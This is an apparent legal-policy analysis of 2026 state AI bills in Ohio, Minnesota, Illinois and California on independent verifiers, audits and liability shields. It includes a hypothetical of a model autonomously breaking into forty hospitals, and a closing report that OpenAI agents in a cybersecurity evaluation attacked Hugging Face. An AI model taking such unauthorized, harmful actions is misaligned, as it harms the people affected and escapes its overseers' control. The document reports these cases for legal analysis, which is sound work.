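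### Who testified in Ohio

The House Technology and Innovation Committee held three hearings on the bill in March 2026. The witness list in the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 628* contains no opponents. Mathews spoke for his bill on March 3. The supporters listed for March 11 were Hadfield, Lauren Wilson of Fathom, Riki Parikh of the Alliance for Secure AI, Greg Allen of the Wadhwani AI Center, and Justin Barnes of the Ohio Chamber of Commerce. Logan Kolas of the American Consumer Institute, the only witness on March 17, registered as an interested party.

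The Ohio Chamber of Commerce supported HB 628, although California's chamber had opposed SB 813. This may be because HB 628 offers businesses more protection than any California version after the first, or the two chambers may have judged their states' politics differently. Plaintiffs' lawyers and consumer groups, who led the attack on immunity in California, are not on the list, perhaps because they thought the bill was unlikely to advance.

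Wilson compared verification to the Underwriters Laboratories mark and called it a "green check", according to *Fathom director Lauren Wilson urges voluntary independent verification for AI* (2026), Citizen Portal's machine-written summary of the hearing. She expected products sold to organizations to be among the first verified, because school systems and health care purchasers might prefer vendors with a mark. If she is right, some companies would seek verification even without legal protection, which weakens the case for such a strong presumption. She also told the committee that verification was one tool among several and was most useful where AI could cause physical harm.

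The hardest questions came at the last hearing, where one legislator said that all the large technology companies wanted the bill and that it felt like "foxes running the hen house", according to Citizen Portal's *Testifier urges guardrails as committee weighs voluntary AI governance* (2026), another machine-written summary. The witness list doesn't reflect that support, since it includes no AI developers, but the worry about who would shape the standards is reasonable. HB 628 requires IVOs to be independent of the industry and leaves the details to rules the attorney general would later write.

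Kolas replied that mandatory rules would cost more and could drive out smaller companies. He and several committee members were concerned that voluntary verification might become compulsory in practice if customers wrote it into contracts, insurers rewarded it, or the industry came to expect it. Chamber of Progress may have had a similar concern in Virginia, although its comment described a legal mandate. This pressure would be an advantage for people who want more outside checking.

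The committee did not vote on the bill at these hearings. FastDemocracy's *License artificial intelligence risk mitigation organizations* showed no floor action as of July 2026, and in September the House's page listed nothing after the March 17 hearing. Ohio's two-year legislative session ends in December 2026, and HB 628 will lapse then unless both chambers pass it first.

### Minnesota omits the rebuttal rules

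Minnesota legislators introduced their version on March 23, 2026. Under the Minnesota Legislature's *SF 4636* (2026), the commissioner of commerce would license IVOs through an advisory council. As in Virginia, applicants would propose acceptable levels of risk, metrics and targets. Verification would be voluntary for companies.

The Minnesota bill would require an applicant to show independence from the "artificial intelligence community", while the Virginia and Ohio bills say "industry". The difference may be a drafting error, since another part of the Minnesota bill also says "industry". Read literally, "community" could exclude university researchers and nonprofit testing groups, who are among the few people outside AI companies able to do the work.

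The bill's last section would create a rebuttable presumption against liability on the same three conditions as Ohio's, but it does not list misconduct or mention clear and convincing evidence.

That omission probably makes the presumption very weak. Under Rule 301 of the Minnesota Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case is of the weaker kind, which contrary evidence is enough to rebut, unless a statute provides otherwise. The hospital patient needs such evidence to reach a jury anyway. If she sued under strict liability, evidence of a defect would be enough. A developer could argue that the legislature must have intended a stronger presumption, but the text contains no stronger rule for a court to apply.

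The same phrase, "a rebuttable presumption against liability", would therefore give developers something close to immunity in Ohio and very little in Minnesota.

Neither the Senate bill nor its House companion advanced far. track.mn's *SF4636* (2026) shows no action after the Senate referred the bill to its commerce committee on the day it was introduced. The companion was in the House commerce committee on April 7, according to FastDemocracy's *HF 4544* (2026). The regular session ended in May, and Minnesota does not carry bills over to a newly elected legislature, so supporters will probably have to reintroduce them in 2027.

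### The constitutional right to a remedy

Ohio's bill could also conflict with the state constitution. Most state constitutions contain a clause, descended from Magna Carta, that guarantees injured people a remedy in court. Article I, section 16 of Ohio's constitution says that courts shall be open and that every person injured in "land, goods, person, or reputation" shall have a remedy by due course of law. Connecticut's constitution has nearly the same guarantee in article first, section 10. Minnesota has such a clause too, but Virginia and California do not.

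Courts have let legislatures limit lawsuits, even though the clauses might seem to forbid this if taken literally. Their reason is that legislatures constantly revise the law of injuries, for example by setting deadlines for suing. The disputes are about how much a legislature can remove and whether it must offer something in return.

Connecticut has the clearer test. In *Gentile v. Altermatt* (1975), the state's Supreme Court considered a no-fault car insurance law that stopped people with minor injuries from suing for pain and suffering. The court held that the clause protects rights that people could enforce in court when the present constitution took effect in 1965, and that the legislature cannot abolish or significantly limit those rights without providing a reasonable alternative. The court upheld the insurance law because injured people received benefits without having to prove fault.

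Negligence claims were well established in 1965, so an immunity like the one in California's first bill would be at serious risk of being struck down in Connecticut. Its defenders could argue that certification is the alternative because it prevents injuries, but that argument is weak because people who are injured anyway would receive nothing. A compensation fund would be a much better alternative. Strict product liability was only just emerging in Connecticut in 1965, so the clause may protect it less. Section 47's evidence clause doesn't raise this problem because it leaves every claim in place.

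Ohio's cases are harder to reconcile. The closest to HB 628 is probably *Primes v. Tyler* (1975), in which the Ohio Supreme Court struck down a statute that barred nonpaying passengers from suing a driver unless the driver's misconduct was willful or wanton. The court found that the statute violated several parts of the state constitution, including section 16. HB 628 would likewise remove the negligence claim for one group of injured people while leaving negligence law in force for everyone else.

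Later decisions have given the legislature more freedom. In *Arbino v. Johnson & Johnson* (2007), the court upheld limits on damages for pain and suffering and on punitive damages, reasoning that section 16 forbids laws that effectively prevent people from obtaining relief. Under these limits, injured people could still recover all their economic losses. In *Ruther v. Kaiser* (2012), the court upheld a four-year limit on medical malpractice claims, even for patients who could not have discovered the error in time. It said the legislature may define which injuries the law recognizes and may even abolish a claim.

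A developer would rely on *Ruther* and argue that Ohio has redefined the wrong, so that the maker of a verified product is liable only for recklessness, dishonesty or disobeying its IVO. The patient would rely on *Primes* and reply that carelessness is still a wrong in Ohio, and that the state has taken away her remedy because a private body certified the product. Her argument seems stronger where the IVO made the mistake, since she would have no realistic way to overcome the presumption. But the recent cases favor the legislature, and the outcome is hard to predict.

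Milder protections are less likely to be struck down. A statute that only limited punitive damages would probably survive in Ohio after *Arbino*. A presumption of due care that ends when the plaintiff produces evidence, or a weak presumption like Minnesota's, keeps almost nobody with a sound claim out of court. Caps on compensation are less certain to survive. In *Brandt v. Pompa* (2022), the Ohio Supreme Court refused to apply the state's limit on pain and suffering damages to a woman who had been sexually abused as a child. Article I, section 19a of the Ohio constitution also forbids any limit on damages for wrongful death.

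This uncertainty would make HB 628 less valuable to developers. Courts would probably rule on the presumption only after someone was injured and challenged it, so a company could pay for verification for years before learning whether the protection was valid.

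## Illinois in 2026: required audits and a separate bill to limit liability

The Illinois legislature considered outside audits and liability protection in separate bills. SB 315 requires the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year and offers them no legal protection in return. SB 3444 would have protected developers from liability for catastrophes without requiring any outside review of their work. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, while SB 3444 stalled in the Senate.

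### The audit that SB 315 requires

SB 315, enacted as Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Only developers above the $500 million revenue threshold need an audit. Illinois is the third state with a law of this type and the first to require an annual independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*.

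The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The act sets no deadline for finishing the first audit, so the first reports may not appear until well after that date.

The auditor checks whether the developer complies with section 10 of the act. That section requires the developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, report on new models, and regularly send the state's emergency management agency summaries of the risks from models the developer uses internally. It also bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The auditor doesn't have to examine whether the developer reports incidents or protects whistleblowers, because those duties are in other sections.

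Most of the auditor's work will probably be comparing what the developer does with its own framework. The act lists ten subjects that the framework must cover, including tests for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased models, but leaves the content to the developer. If a developer commits in its framework to giving outside specialists two weeks to attack the safeguards before each release, but gives them only four days, the auditor should report a deviation. If the developer committed only to "appropriate testing", four days might be enough.

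The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible for compliance have real authority. The law firm Cooley (2026) sees this as a shift from documenting how a company manages risk to demonstrating that its processes work. That is accurate, but the act doesn't tell the auditor to test a model or decide whether it is safe enough to release.

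Unlike the IVO bills, SB 315 does not have a state body approve auditors in advance. An auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but may not make payment depend on the result.

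The developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it publishes. The developer can require the auditor to read them on the developer's premises and can restrict note-taking and copying.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It can remove trade secrets and information that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must explain the redactions as far as those concerns allow. State officials also receive the redacted copy, and the act gives them no express right to the full report. Another provision exempts any unredacted copies the state holds from public records requests, so the drafters apparently expected officials to obtain some.

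A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Only the attorney general can seek these penalties, which are small for the companies involved. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $47 billion a year in May 2026, according to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, so it would take in $3 million in about half an hour.

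The act creates no right for injured people to sue over violations, but it preserves their rights and remedies under existing law. Audit findings do not make the developer liable to injured people, and a clean audit creates no defense or presumption.

### SB 3444's protection for catastrophes

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for "critical harms", defined as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in property damage, that a frontier model caused or materially enabled. The harm had to involve either a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or conduct that the model carried out without meaningful human intervention and that would be a crime if a person did it.

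A developer qualified only if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. It also had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a report at release summarizing its risk assessments. It did not need either document if it expected no material difference between the model and one it had already evaluated in a similar way.

None of this required an outside check. The protocol had to describe "whether and how" the developer would use third parties, so a developer could say it would use none. A company with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency evaluate its models. The federal route did involve outsiders, but a developer would keep its liability protection even if its model did badly on every federal test.

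The bill was loosely drafted. A developer that used the European or federal route would be "deemed to have complied" with the whole subsection that set the conditions, which included the exception for recklessness. Read literally, this wording would have let the agreement alone protect even a reckless developer, though a court would probably have applied the phrase only to the publishing requirements. The bill also did not specify who had to prove recklessness or its absence. The burden might have fallen on the developer, as the party claiming protection, which would have been much better for victims than Ohio's HB 628.

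The hospital patient could still have sued for negligence under SB 3444, because the attack injured one person. Suppose instead that the attacker only gave the model a goal, and the model broke into forty hospitals on its own and seriously injured 150 patients. If the developer had met the bill's conditions, the patient would have lost both her negligence and strict liability claims, because so many other people were hurt. The engineer's message would then have mattered only as evidence that the release was reckless.

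Ball had considered limiting the full safe harbor to incidents below a threshold, and Freedman wanted to exclude the largest harms from SB 813's immunity. SB 3444 instead protected developers only for incidents above the threshold. Lawsuits are already a weak deterrent for companies that can't pay the full damages, and the bill would have removed most of the deterrence that remained. Congress limited liability for nuclear accidents in the Price-Anderson Act, but it required reactor operators to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund for victims, neither of which SB 3444 required of developers.

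*Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) quotes two law professors who criticized the bill. Anat Lior said that a company's state of mind usually doesn't matter when a highly dangerous activity causes harm, so requiring intent or recklessness set the bar "very low". Her comparison assumes that courts would treat frontier AI like such activities, which is not settled, but the bill's standard was also far more lenient than ordinary negligence. Gabriel Weil of Touro University called the approach "pretty indefensible", because developers would get nearly total protection from liability for extreme events in exchange for very little.

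The Senate extended the committee deadline three times, then returned the bill to its Assignments Committee on May 22 without a recorded vote, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). The bill could in theory be revived before the current legislature's term ends in January 2027.

### OpenAI, Anthropic and the trade groups

OpenAI supported SB 3444 at first. Caitlin Niedermeyer testified for the company that a federal framework would be better than a "patchwork of inconsistent state requirements", according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic opposed the bill. Cesar Fernandez, its head of state and local government relations, told Munis that transparency legislation should not provide a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". Fernandez overstated the bill's reach, since developers would still have been liable for smaller harms.

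Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that Niedermeyer wrote to the Illinois Senate on OpenAI's behalf in May, saying "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444." She said OpenAI had backed the bill for its contribution to a coordinated approach to safety and had been silent on liability. This explanation is hard to accept because the protocol and the report were only conditions for getting the liability shield, so without it the bill would have required almost nothing. The bill's sponsor had also described it as "an initiative of OpenAI".

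OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315, which began as SB 3261. Anthropic was already supporting SB 3261 in April. According to Munis, that version also covered children's safety and would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. The enacted law has no such provision, so Illinois dropped this expansion of liability as well as the separate proposal to limit it.

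OpenAI said in *Intelligence as a Utility* that it supported SB 315 because the bill focused on the most capable models and the most serious harms, and closely followed the laws in California and New York. In July, the company's chief global affairs officer explained this position more fully in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026). He described a strategy of "reverse federalism", in which states pass matching laws that Congress can later turn into a national standard. He considered independent audits an essential part of that standard, but warned states against adding much else and thought they should leave highly technical reviews to federal experts.

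The audit was probably a modest concession to make for that strategy. Large developers already had to write safety frameworks for other states, and SB 315 lets them choose the auditor and write most of the standard the auditor applies. Their large competitors have to pay for audits too. Transformer took the two endorsements as a sign that frontier companies did not expect compliance to be onerous. Because the audits are mandatory, the state also didn't need to offer protection from lawsuits to get companies to take part. Public criticism of SB 3444 may have influenced OpenAI as well, though its reasons for changing course are uncertain.

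Industry trade groups opposed SB 315, including the American Innovators Network, which is backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, and NetChoice, whose members include large internet companies. NetChoice's *Testimony in Opposition to Illinois SB 315* (2026) argued that the state was ordering companies to hire auditors who did not exist, to apply standards nobody had written. It asked legislators to remove the audit requirement or first study whether it was feasible, much as Virginia had done with licensing. NetChoice also objected to a ban on releasing models that posed "unreasonable catastrophic risk". The enacted law contains no such ban, but NetChoice's complaint about missing standards still applies.

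Despite the opposition, the bill passed the House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Illinois Clears Landmark AI Safety Bill* (2026). Build American AI, a group tied to a political fund that Andreessen Horowitz also backs, announced its support after the bill passed.

### What each bill would reward

SB 315 penalizes developers for breaking their promises, which gives them a reason to promise less. Replacing "two weeks of outside testing" with "appropriate testing" makes a clean audit easier to get without making the model safer. Developers must publish any material change to their framework, with a justification, within 30 days, which makes it harder to weaken a promise quietly. A company writing its first framework has more freedom to keep it vague.

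A developer also gains little under SB 315 from choosing a demanding auditor, because an easy audit satisfies the law just as well. A demanding audit could still benefit the developer if customers, insurers or juries can tell the difference.

SB 3444 would have required the protocol to describe how the developer would monitor for critical harm after release, but liability protection would have depended only on following the protocol before release. A developer could have stopped monitoring the day after release and kept its protection unless a court found that reckless. There might have been no check on whether it had followed the protocol at all until people had died and their families had sued.

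The liability shield would also have led to very little new safety work. California's SB 53 already required similar documents, and SB 3444 treated compliance with another state's "substantially similar" framework as compliance with its own terms. A developer that obeyed California law could probably have claimed the Illinois shield without doing anything more.

Legislators could have combined the two bills by limiting liability only for developers that passed an SB 315 audit. That would have given developers a reason to pass, but victims of a catastrophe would have lost their claims because the developer had met a standard it wrote itself.

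### The audit report in a negligence case

SB 315 has no clause about evidence, so Illinois judges will apply the ordinary rules, and the same kind of report could help either side.

Suppose the attack on the hospital happens in Illinois in 2029. Six months earlier, the developer published an audit report showing that it had released two previous models before finishing the security tests promised in its framework. The auditor recommended blocking every release until the tests were complete, and the developer ignored the advice. The patient's lawyers could use the report to show that the developer knew its release process was unreliable and that a practical remedy existed. Together with the engineer's message, the report would make the release look like part of a pattern and might support a claim for punitive damages.

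Her lawyers could also argue that the developer broke the law, since the act requires it to follow its framework. Illinois courts generally treat violation of a safety statute as evidence of negligence if the legislature meant to protect people like the plaintiff from that kind of injury. The act's bar on private suits wouldn't by itself defeat this argument, because she would be suing for negligence and not under the act. But the developer would have a good reply, because the act is about catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, and it covers cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Here a person directed the attack and one patient was hurt.

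If the judge accepted that reply, the report could still be relevant, because the same safeguards may protect against both large and small attacks. The plaintiff would have to connect the auditor's finding to her injury, so a finding that the developer published a revised framework twelve days late would not help her.

If the audit was clean, the developer would show it to the jury as evidence of care. It would probably be even more useful against a claim for punitive damages. The patient's lawyers would respond that the developer wrote the framework, and would ask whether the auditor saw the engineer's message. The message may not have existed at the time of the audit, since the engineer sent it three weeks before the release and an annual audit could have ended months earlier.

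Either side might need the auditor to testify. An audit report is an out-of-court statement, so a party that wants the jury to accept the report's findings as true generally needs a witness or an exception to the hearsay rule. The patient could avoid this requirement by using the report only to prove that the developer had been warned. The act makes witnesses easier to find, because the lead auditor must sign the report and list everyone who worked on it.

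Her lawyers would also want the parts of the report that the developer removed before publication. The act exempts unredacted copies and any auditor's papers held by the state from public records requests, but it doesn't make them privileged in a private lawsuit. A judge could order the developer to produce the full report, probably on condition that the lawyers keep it confidential. The developer must keep that report for as long as it deploys the model, plus five years. The auditor's notes might not exist, because the developer can restrict note-taking. A company worried about lawsuits has a reason to do so, although jurors may then find a clean report less convincing.

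## Summer 2026: California enacts verification without a liability shield

Governor Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026, and a companion bill, AB 1405, became law the same day. Both laws concern AI auditors, but neither requires developers to be audited, as the law Illinois adopted in July does. SB 813 lets the state designate independent verification organizations (IVOs), which developers may choose to hire. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to join a public registry before they sell certain kinds of audit. Neither law gives developers immunity, an affirmative defense or a presumption. The closest either comes to legal protection is one sentence in SB 813 about how courts should treat an audit.

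### How the bill lost its commission

McNerney removed the presumption of due care in January, before SB 813 reached the Assembly. Negotiations there were mostly about the commission that would supervise the IVOs.

In June he moved the commission to the state's new Business and Consumer Services Agency and gave it a much larger job, according to a July analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's staff. The commission would write "minimum compliance standards" for checking whether an AI system met state law, and "advanced safety standards" for systems that went well beyond the law. This version of the bill was the closest to Hadfield and Clark's design, because a public body would decide what counted as safe and private experts would check for it. The philanthropic organization Omidyar Network supported the two bills as companions in its letter *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)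 Artificial intelligence* (2026), and the committee's staff quoted its praise for this division of labor.

The commission would also have sat alongside the new agency that Newsom had chosen Rohit Chopra to run. As an FTC commissioner, Chopra had criticized the children's privacy programs.

The committee approved the bill 11–2 on July 1 (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *Assembly Committee Rollcalls*, 2026). Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wanted the Legislature to appoint some of the commission's members, so McNerney amended the bill to let the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee appoint one each. The same amendments added the sentence about audits in court. The staff described that sentence only as a response to stakeholder feedback and did not say who had asked for it.

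Cost was a serious problem for the commission. In an estimate reproduced by CalMatters, the Assembly Appropriations Committee expected ongoing costs, probably in the tens of millions of dollars. The state would have had to hire AI experts to turn working groups' advice into standards, put the standards through formal rulemaking, and keep revising them. By comparison, the Government Operations Agency had expected an earlier version of AB 1405's registry to cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025).

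On August 24 McNerney deleted the commission and both sets of standards, and gave the remaining work to the Government Operations Agency. The final analyses contain no explanation for the change, but the most likely reason is cost. The change also addressed the Chamber of Commerce's complaint that seven people could not judge standards for every industry, and it took the IVOs out of Chopra's agency.

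The Assembly voted 54–18 that day to suspend a rule so the bill could leave committee. McNerney amended it again on August 26, and both houses voted on August 30. No committee held a hearing on the version that became law, which may be why parts of it are hard to interpret. The Assembly's last analysis lists the cost as unknown. The Senate's last analysis repeats old estimates for designating MROs, the presumption's effect on the courts, and the commission, although the bill no longer contained those provisions.

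The Assembly passed the bill 67–6. LegiScan lists the Senate's final vote as 37–0 in the bill's history but 39–0 in the roll call. The most likely explanation is that two senators added their votes after the clerk announced the result. If the roll call is right, at least six of the seven senators who had opposed the bill in January changed their votes.

### What SB 813 requires

The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to decide what applicants must submit, how it will judge them, and how it will suspend or remove an IVO that performs badly. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks, metrics and methods they plan to use. The agency must consider at least whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system in operation, has enough technical experts, manages conflicts of interest, and is free from control by the companies it assesses.

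An IVO can accept payment from a company it assesses, at reasonable market rates, but neither the payment nor its amount can depend on the result. The stricter August 24 draft required an IVO to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company. Two days later McNerney removed the word "financial". The Assembly's final summary still described IVOs as financially independent, which is misleading, because an IVO could earn most of its income from one developer and still satisfy the rule on payment. The agency could address that through its criteria, since it must consider whether financial relationships affect an IVO's judgment.

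The agency's removal procedures must take account of false statements, conflicts of interest, poor records, weak cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's competence. Earlier versions also let the state revoke an IVO's status if a product it had approved caused serious harm. The enacted list omits this ground, although such harm could be evidence of incompetence.

The enacted law also no longer mentions certificates. In every version through January 2026, the verifier certified particular models and withdrew the certificate from those that fell short. The enacted law defines an IVO by its expertise and does not specify what it must produce. It also drops the January requirement that applicants define an acceptable level of risk with measurable targets. A developer may receive a long report that doesn't clearly state whether its model passed.

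Each IVO must report annually to the agency and the Legislature on its standards and methods, and on changes to its governance, funding and the information in its application. The January version also required the reports to include combined assessment results and a record of whether companies made the corrections that IVOs prescribed. The enacted law doesn't require an IVO to report how many companies it assessed or how many did badly. Hadfield and Freedman had defended private verifiers on the assumption that the government would check their results, but California will not routinely collect those results.

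The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies, then report their findings to the Legislature. The law sets no deadline for that report or for designating the first IVO. It also does not authorize the agency to charge applicants a fee, so the work will depend on the state budget.

The law does not require anyone to hire an IVO or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. Designating IVOs is not a state endorsement of any AI system, and the agency must post a notice saying so on its website. Failing to follow one of the standards does not, by itself, make a company liable.

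### The auditor registry in AB 1405

AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, regulates a larger group than SB 813 does. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the bill bars anyone from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit after January 1, 2029 without joining a registry run by the Government Operations Agency. A covered audit checks internal controls for compliance with state law.

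Joining looks easy. An auditor pays a fee and provides contact details, any professional certifications, a list of the laws it audits under, and a description of its procedures and the standards it applies. The law doesn't require an auditor to pass an examination or a test of technical skill to join, so the system is more like a public directory with rules of conduct than a license.

An auditor may not have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, apart from reasonable pay for the audit, and may not audit systems that it helped to build. It also can't assign someone to an audit if the audited company employed that person in a related role during the previous 12 months. The rule on auditors moving to the company is weaker than in the 2025 version, which barred an auditor from taking a job there for 12 months after the audit. The enacted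 law only bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job while they are working on the audit, so they could join the company as soon as the audit ends.

Accountants licensed in California can satisfy the independence and reporting rules by following their profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant broke the law, the California Board of Accountancy investigates. Other auditors can lose their registration after written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The act sets no penalty for selling audits without registering, though California's unfair competition law generally lets public prosecutors sue businesses that break other laws.

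According to a California Assembly analysis, in 2025 the bill covered only audits that a state statute required an independent third party to perform. That definition would have covered very little. The Assembly committee's staff found in July 2026 that California had never enacted an independent audit requirement for AI, although early drafts of SB 53, the chatbot law SB 243 and several other bills had contained one. The enacted definition includes voluntary audits. If a developer hires an accounting firm to check whether it follows its SB 53 framework, the firm will have to register.

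The new definition may also be too broad. It does not mention an outside auditor, and the ban applies to any "person" who conducts a covered audit, so read literally, the act would require a developer's own compliance team to register. A court would probably reject that reading, because the rest of the act concerns auditors who work for someone else.

Together, SB 813 and AB 1405 leave it unclear whether a laboratory that only tests models for their ability to help build weapons can become an IVO. SB 813 defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts a "covered audit" for a third party. Such a laboratory doesn't check controls for compliance with state law, so it might not count as an auditor. Another provision allows an IVO to register without doing compliance audits, and seems intended to solve this problem. The sensible reading is that the laboratory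 can become an IVO for its testing and needs to join the AB 1405 registry only if it also sells compliance audits.

Both laws would matter more if the state later required audits. Justine Gluck, an analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex (2026) that they were a first step toward such a requirement. In a letter opposing AB 1405, four trade groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, called the supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and asked for professional standards. The committee's staff concluded from the letter that the main obstacle to required audits was the lack of rules about who could perform them, which gave legislators a reason to regulate auditors first.

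### How the two sides changed

Fathom sponsored the bill throughout, but its argument for the bill changed. In January, it still said that SB 813 would reduce legal risk. In the letter quoted in the Assembly's final analysis, it argued that IVOs could update their methods quickly, put experts in charge, work across state lines, and give careful companies a market advantage, but it did not mention protection from lawsuits.

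Anthropic was the only frontier developer that CalMatters listed as taking a position. It supported the final bill and said IVOs could "check the homework" of developers by testing the models themselves, while ordinary audits examined internal controls. That is closer to what Anthropic hopes IVOs will do than to the text, which doesn't require them to test anything. The company also wanted the state to go further. In 2024 it had argued for developing outside testing gradually, but by June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was calling for mandatory tests and government power to block unsafe models. Supporting a voluntary law with no liability shield was consistent with that position because the law would help create the testers a mandatory system would need.

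The consumer groups that had attacked the immunity in 2025 are not listed as opponents in either the July analysis or the Senate's final one. CalMatters still lists the Consumer Attorneys of California and three of its allies as opponents, but its list combines positions from different stages of the bill. The simplest explanation is that SB 813 no longer threatened anyone's claim, although the groups may just not have written again.

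Industry groups still objected after the bill lost its liability shield. In July the Chamber of Commerce would have dropped its opposition in return for amendments. TechNet remained opposed and warned that Ohio, Connecticut and California would each define good practice differently. The Senate's final analysis lists only one opponent, a trade group called the Business Software Alliance. That list covers positions on a text less than a week old, so it doesn't prove that the other groups had changed their minds.

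The Business Software Alliance thought a state system was premature and preferred national and international accreditation. On lawsuits, it also objected that the bill gave "identified standards" a role in litigation without defining them, and that voluntary audits could become something companies were expected to have. The first objection is plainly right. Whether the second is right depends on how courts treat a company that has no audit.

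### The relevance clause

Section 8898.4(b) of the Government Code applies when someone alleges that a defendant's development, modification or use of AI caused harm. An audit is then "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action" if the auditor followed "a standard identified under this chapter".

In July the clause referred to a standard "published" under the chapter, which clearly meant one published by the commission. After McNerney deleted the commission, nobody was assigned to write standards, and he changed the word to "identified". The enacted law requires the Government Operations Agency to "identify and consider" existing standards while it develops criteria for IVOs, and requires working groups to give their views on identifying standards.

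If the agency reviewed forty documents, including the international standard for managing AI systems and a short guide by a little-known consultancy, then on the broadest reading it would have identified forty standards. An audit that followed the consultancy's guide would satisfy the clause even if the agency thought the guide was poor. A more sensible reading requires the agency to select a standard as suitable for audits. A developer might also argue that the agency identifies an IVO's methods as a standard when it designates that IVO. This argument is weaker because the law refers to those methods separately, as benchmarks, metrics and methodologies.

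The agency could prevent most of these disputes by publishing a list. The law doesn't clearly require one, since the duty to publish covers "requirements or criteria" and does not mention standards.

The clause also doesn't require the auditor to be an IVO, a registered auditor, or even someone from outside the company. If an identified standard permits internal audits, a developer could argue that its own staff's work qualifies. The patient in the hospital case would reply that the whole chapter is about outside auditors, and she would probably win that point.

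### What the clause adds to existing law

The clause adds very little for an ordinary negligence claim, because a competent audit of a developer's release process already met the test for relevant evidence. Under section 210 of California's Evidence Code, evidence is relevant if it has any tendency in reason to prove or disprove a disputed fact that matters to the case, and section 351 makes relevant evidence admissible unless a statute excludes it.

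The clause does not use the word "admissible" or change the burden of proof. An audit report can still be hearsay, and a judge can still exclude it under section 352 if the risk of unfair prejudice, confusion or wasted time substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

The clause could matter more when the audit didn't examine the model that caused the injury. Until August 24, it covered only an audit "on the system or model". McNerney removed those words, so an audit of the company's general procedures now qualifies, and perhaps an audit of an earlier model. The patient could otherwise argue that a 2028 audit of one model proves nothing about a different model released in 2029. Under the clause, the judge would have to start from the position that the audit is relevant, and the patient's lawyers would need to rely on section 352 or persuade the jury to give the audit little weight.

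In strict liability, under *Kim*, the manufacturer's care is not at issue. The relevance clause, however, covers every action over harm from AI and does not distinguish negligence from strict liability. A developer could therefore argue that the Legislature has made an audit of its procedures relevant even where the only question is whether the model was defective. The better answer is that evidence can be relevant to a lawsuit without being relevant to every issue in it. A judge could admit the audit as evidence of the model's risks and benefits, if it was useful for assessing them, and instruct the jury not to treat it as proof of care.

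Without the words "not conclusive," a developer with an excellent audit might have asked a California judge to end the case under the Restatement's exception for recent, expert standards. The clause makes this much harder, because an audit alone cannot decide the case.

### Bad audits and missing audits

Both plaintiffs and defendants can use the clause, because it applies if the auditor followed the standard, whether or not the company passed. If an auditor follows the standard and finds that the developer ignored its own security tests, the clause makes that audit relevant. Read strictly, the clause covers only "the fact" that an audit took place, so the ordinary rules of evidence would govern whether the findings are admitted, though a jury could hardly make sense of that fact without the findings.

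AB 1405 should make a bad audit easier to use in a lawsuit. A registered auditor's report must describe, where appropriate, how to correct each deficiency, and must state whether the company followed its own safety protocols. It must also explain the audit's limits, including any important gaps in the auditor's access. If the auditor never saw the engineer's message in the hospital case, this explanation might show whether the developer had withheld the relevant records. The auditor must keep the report and its supporting documents for at least ten years, by which time most lawsuits over the product would have begun.

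The patient would still have to obtain the report, which her lawyers could demand once she had sued. AB 1405 requires the auditor to give it to the company but does not require anyone to publish it or send it to the state, so a company can publicize only its favorable audits. A developer that commissioned the audit through its own lawyers might claim that it was confidential legal advice, and the relevance clause does not override such a claim. The claim might fail, particularly if the developer wanted to show the jury other parts of the same audit.

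The clause doesn't cover a company that never had an audit. SB 813 provides that the chapter itself requires no audit, but it doesn't forbid a lawyer from mentioning that a company went without one. Under the ordinary rules, if most developers of similar models had undergone audits by 2030, a plaintiff could cite that as evidence of what a careful company does. The missing audit would prove little if hardly any developers had undergone one, although a jury could still find the whole industry careless. The Business Software Alliance's worry about a de facto expectation is therefore reasonable, but the expectation would come mainly from what companies did and from existing negligence law. The clause adds to it only by making the audits look more official.

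### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On November 16, California sued OpenAI over the attack, alleging that it was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026).

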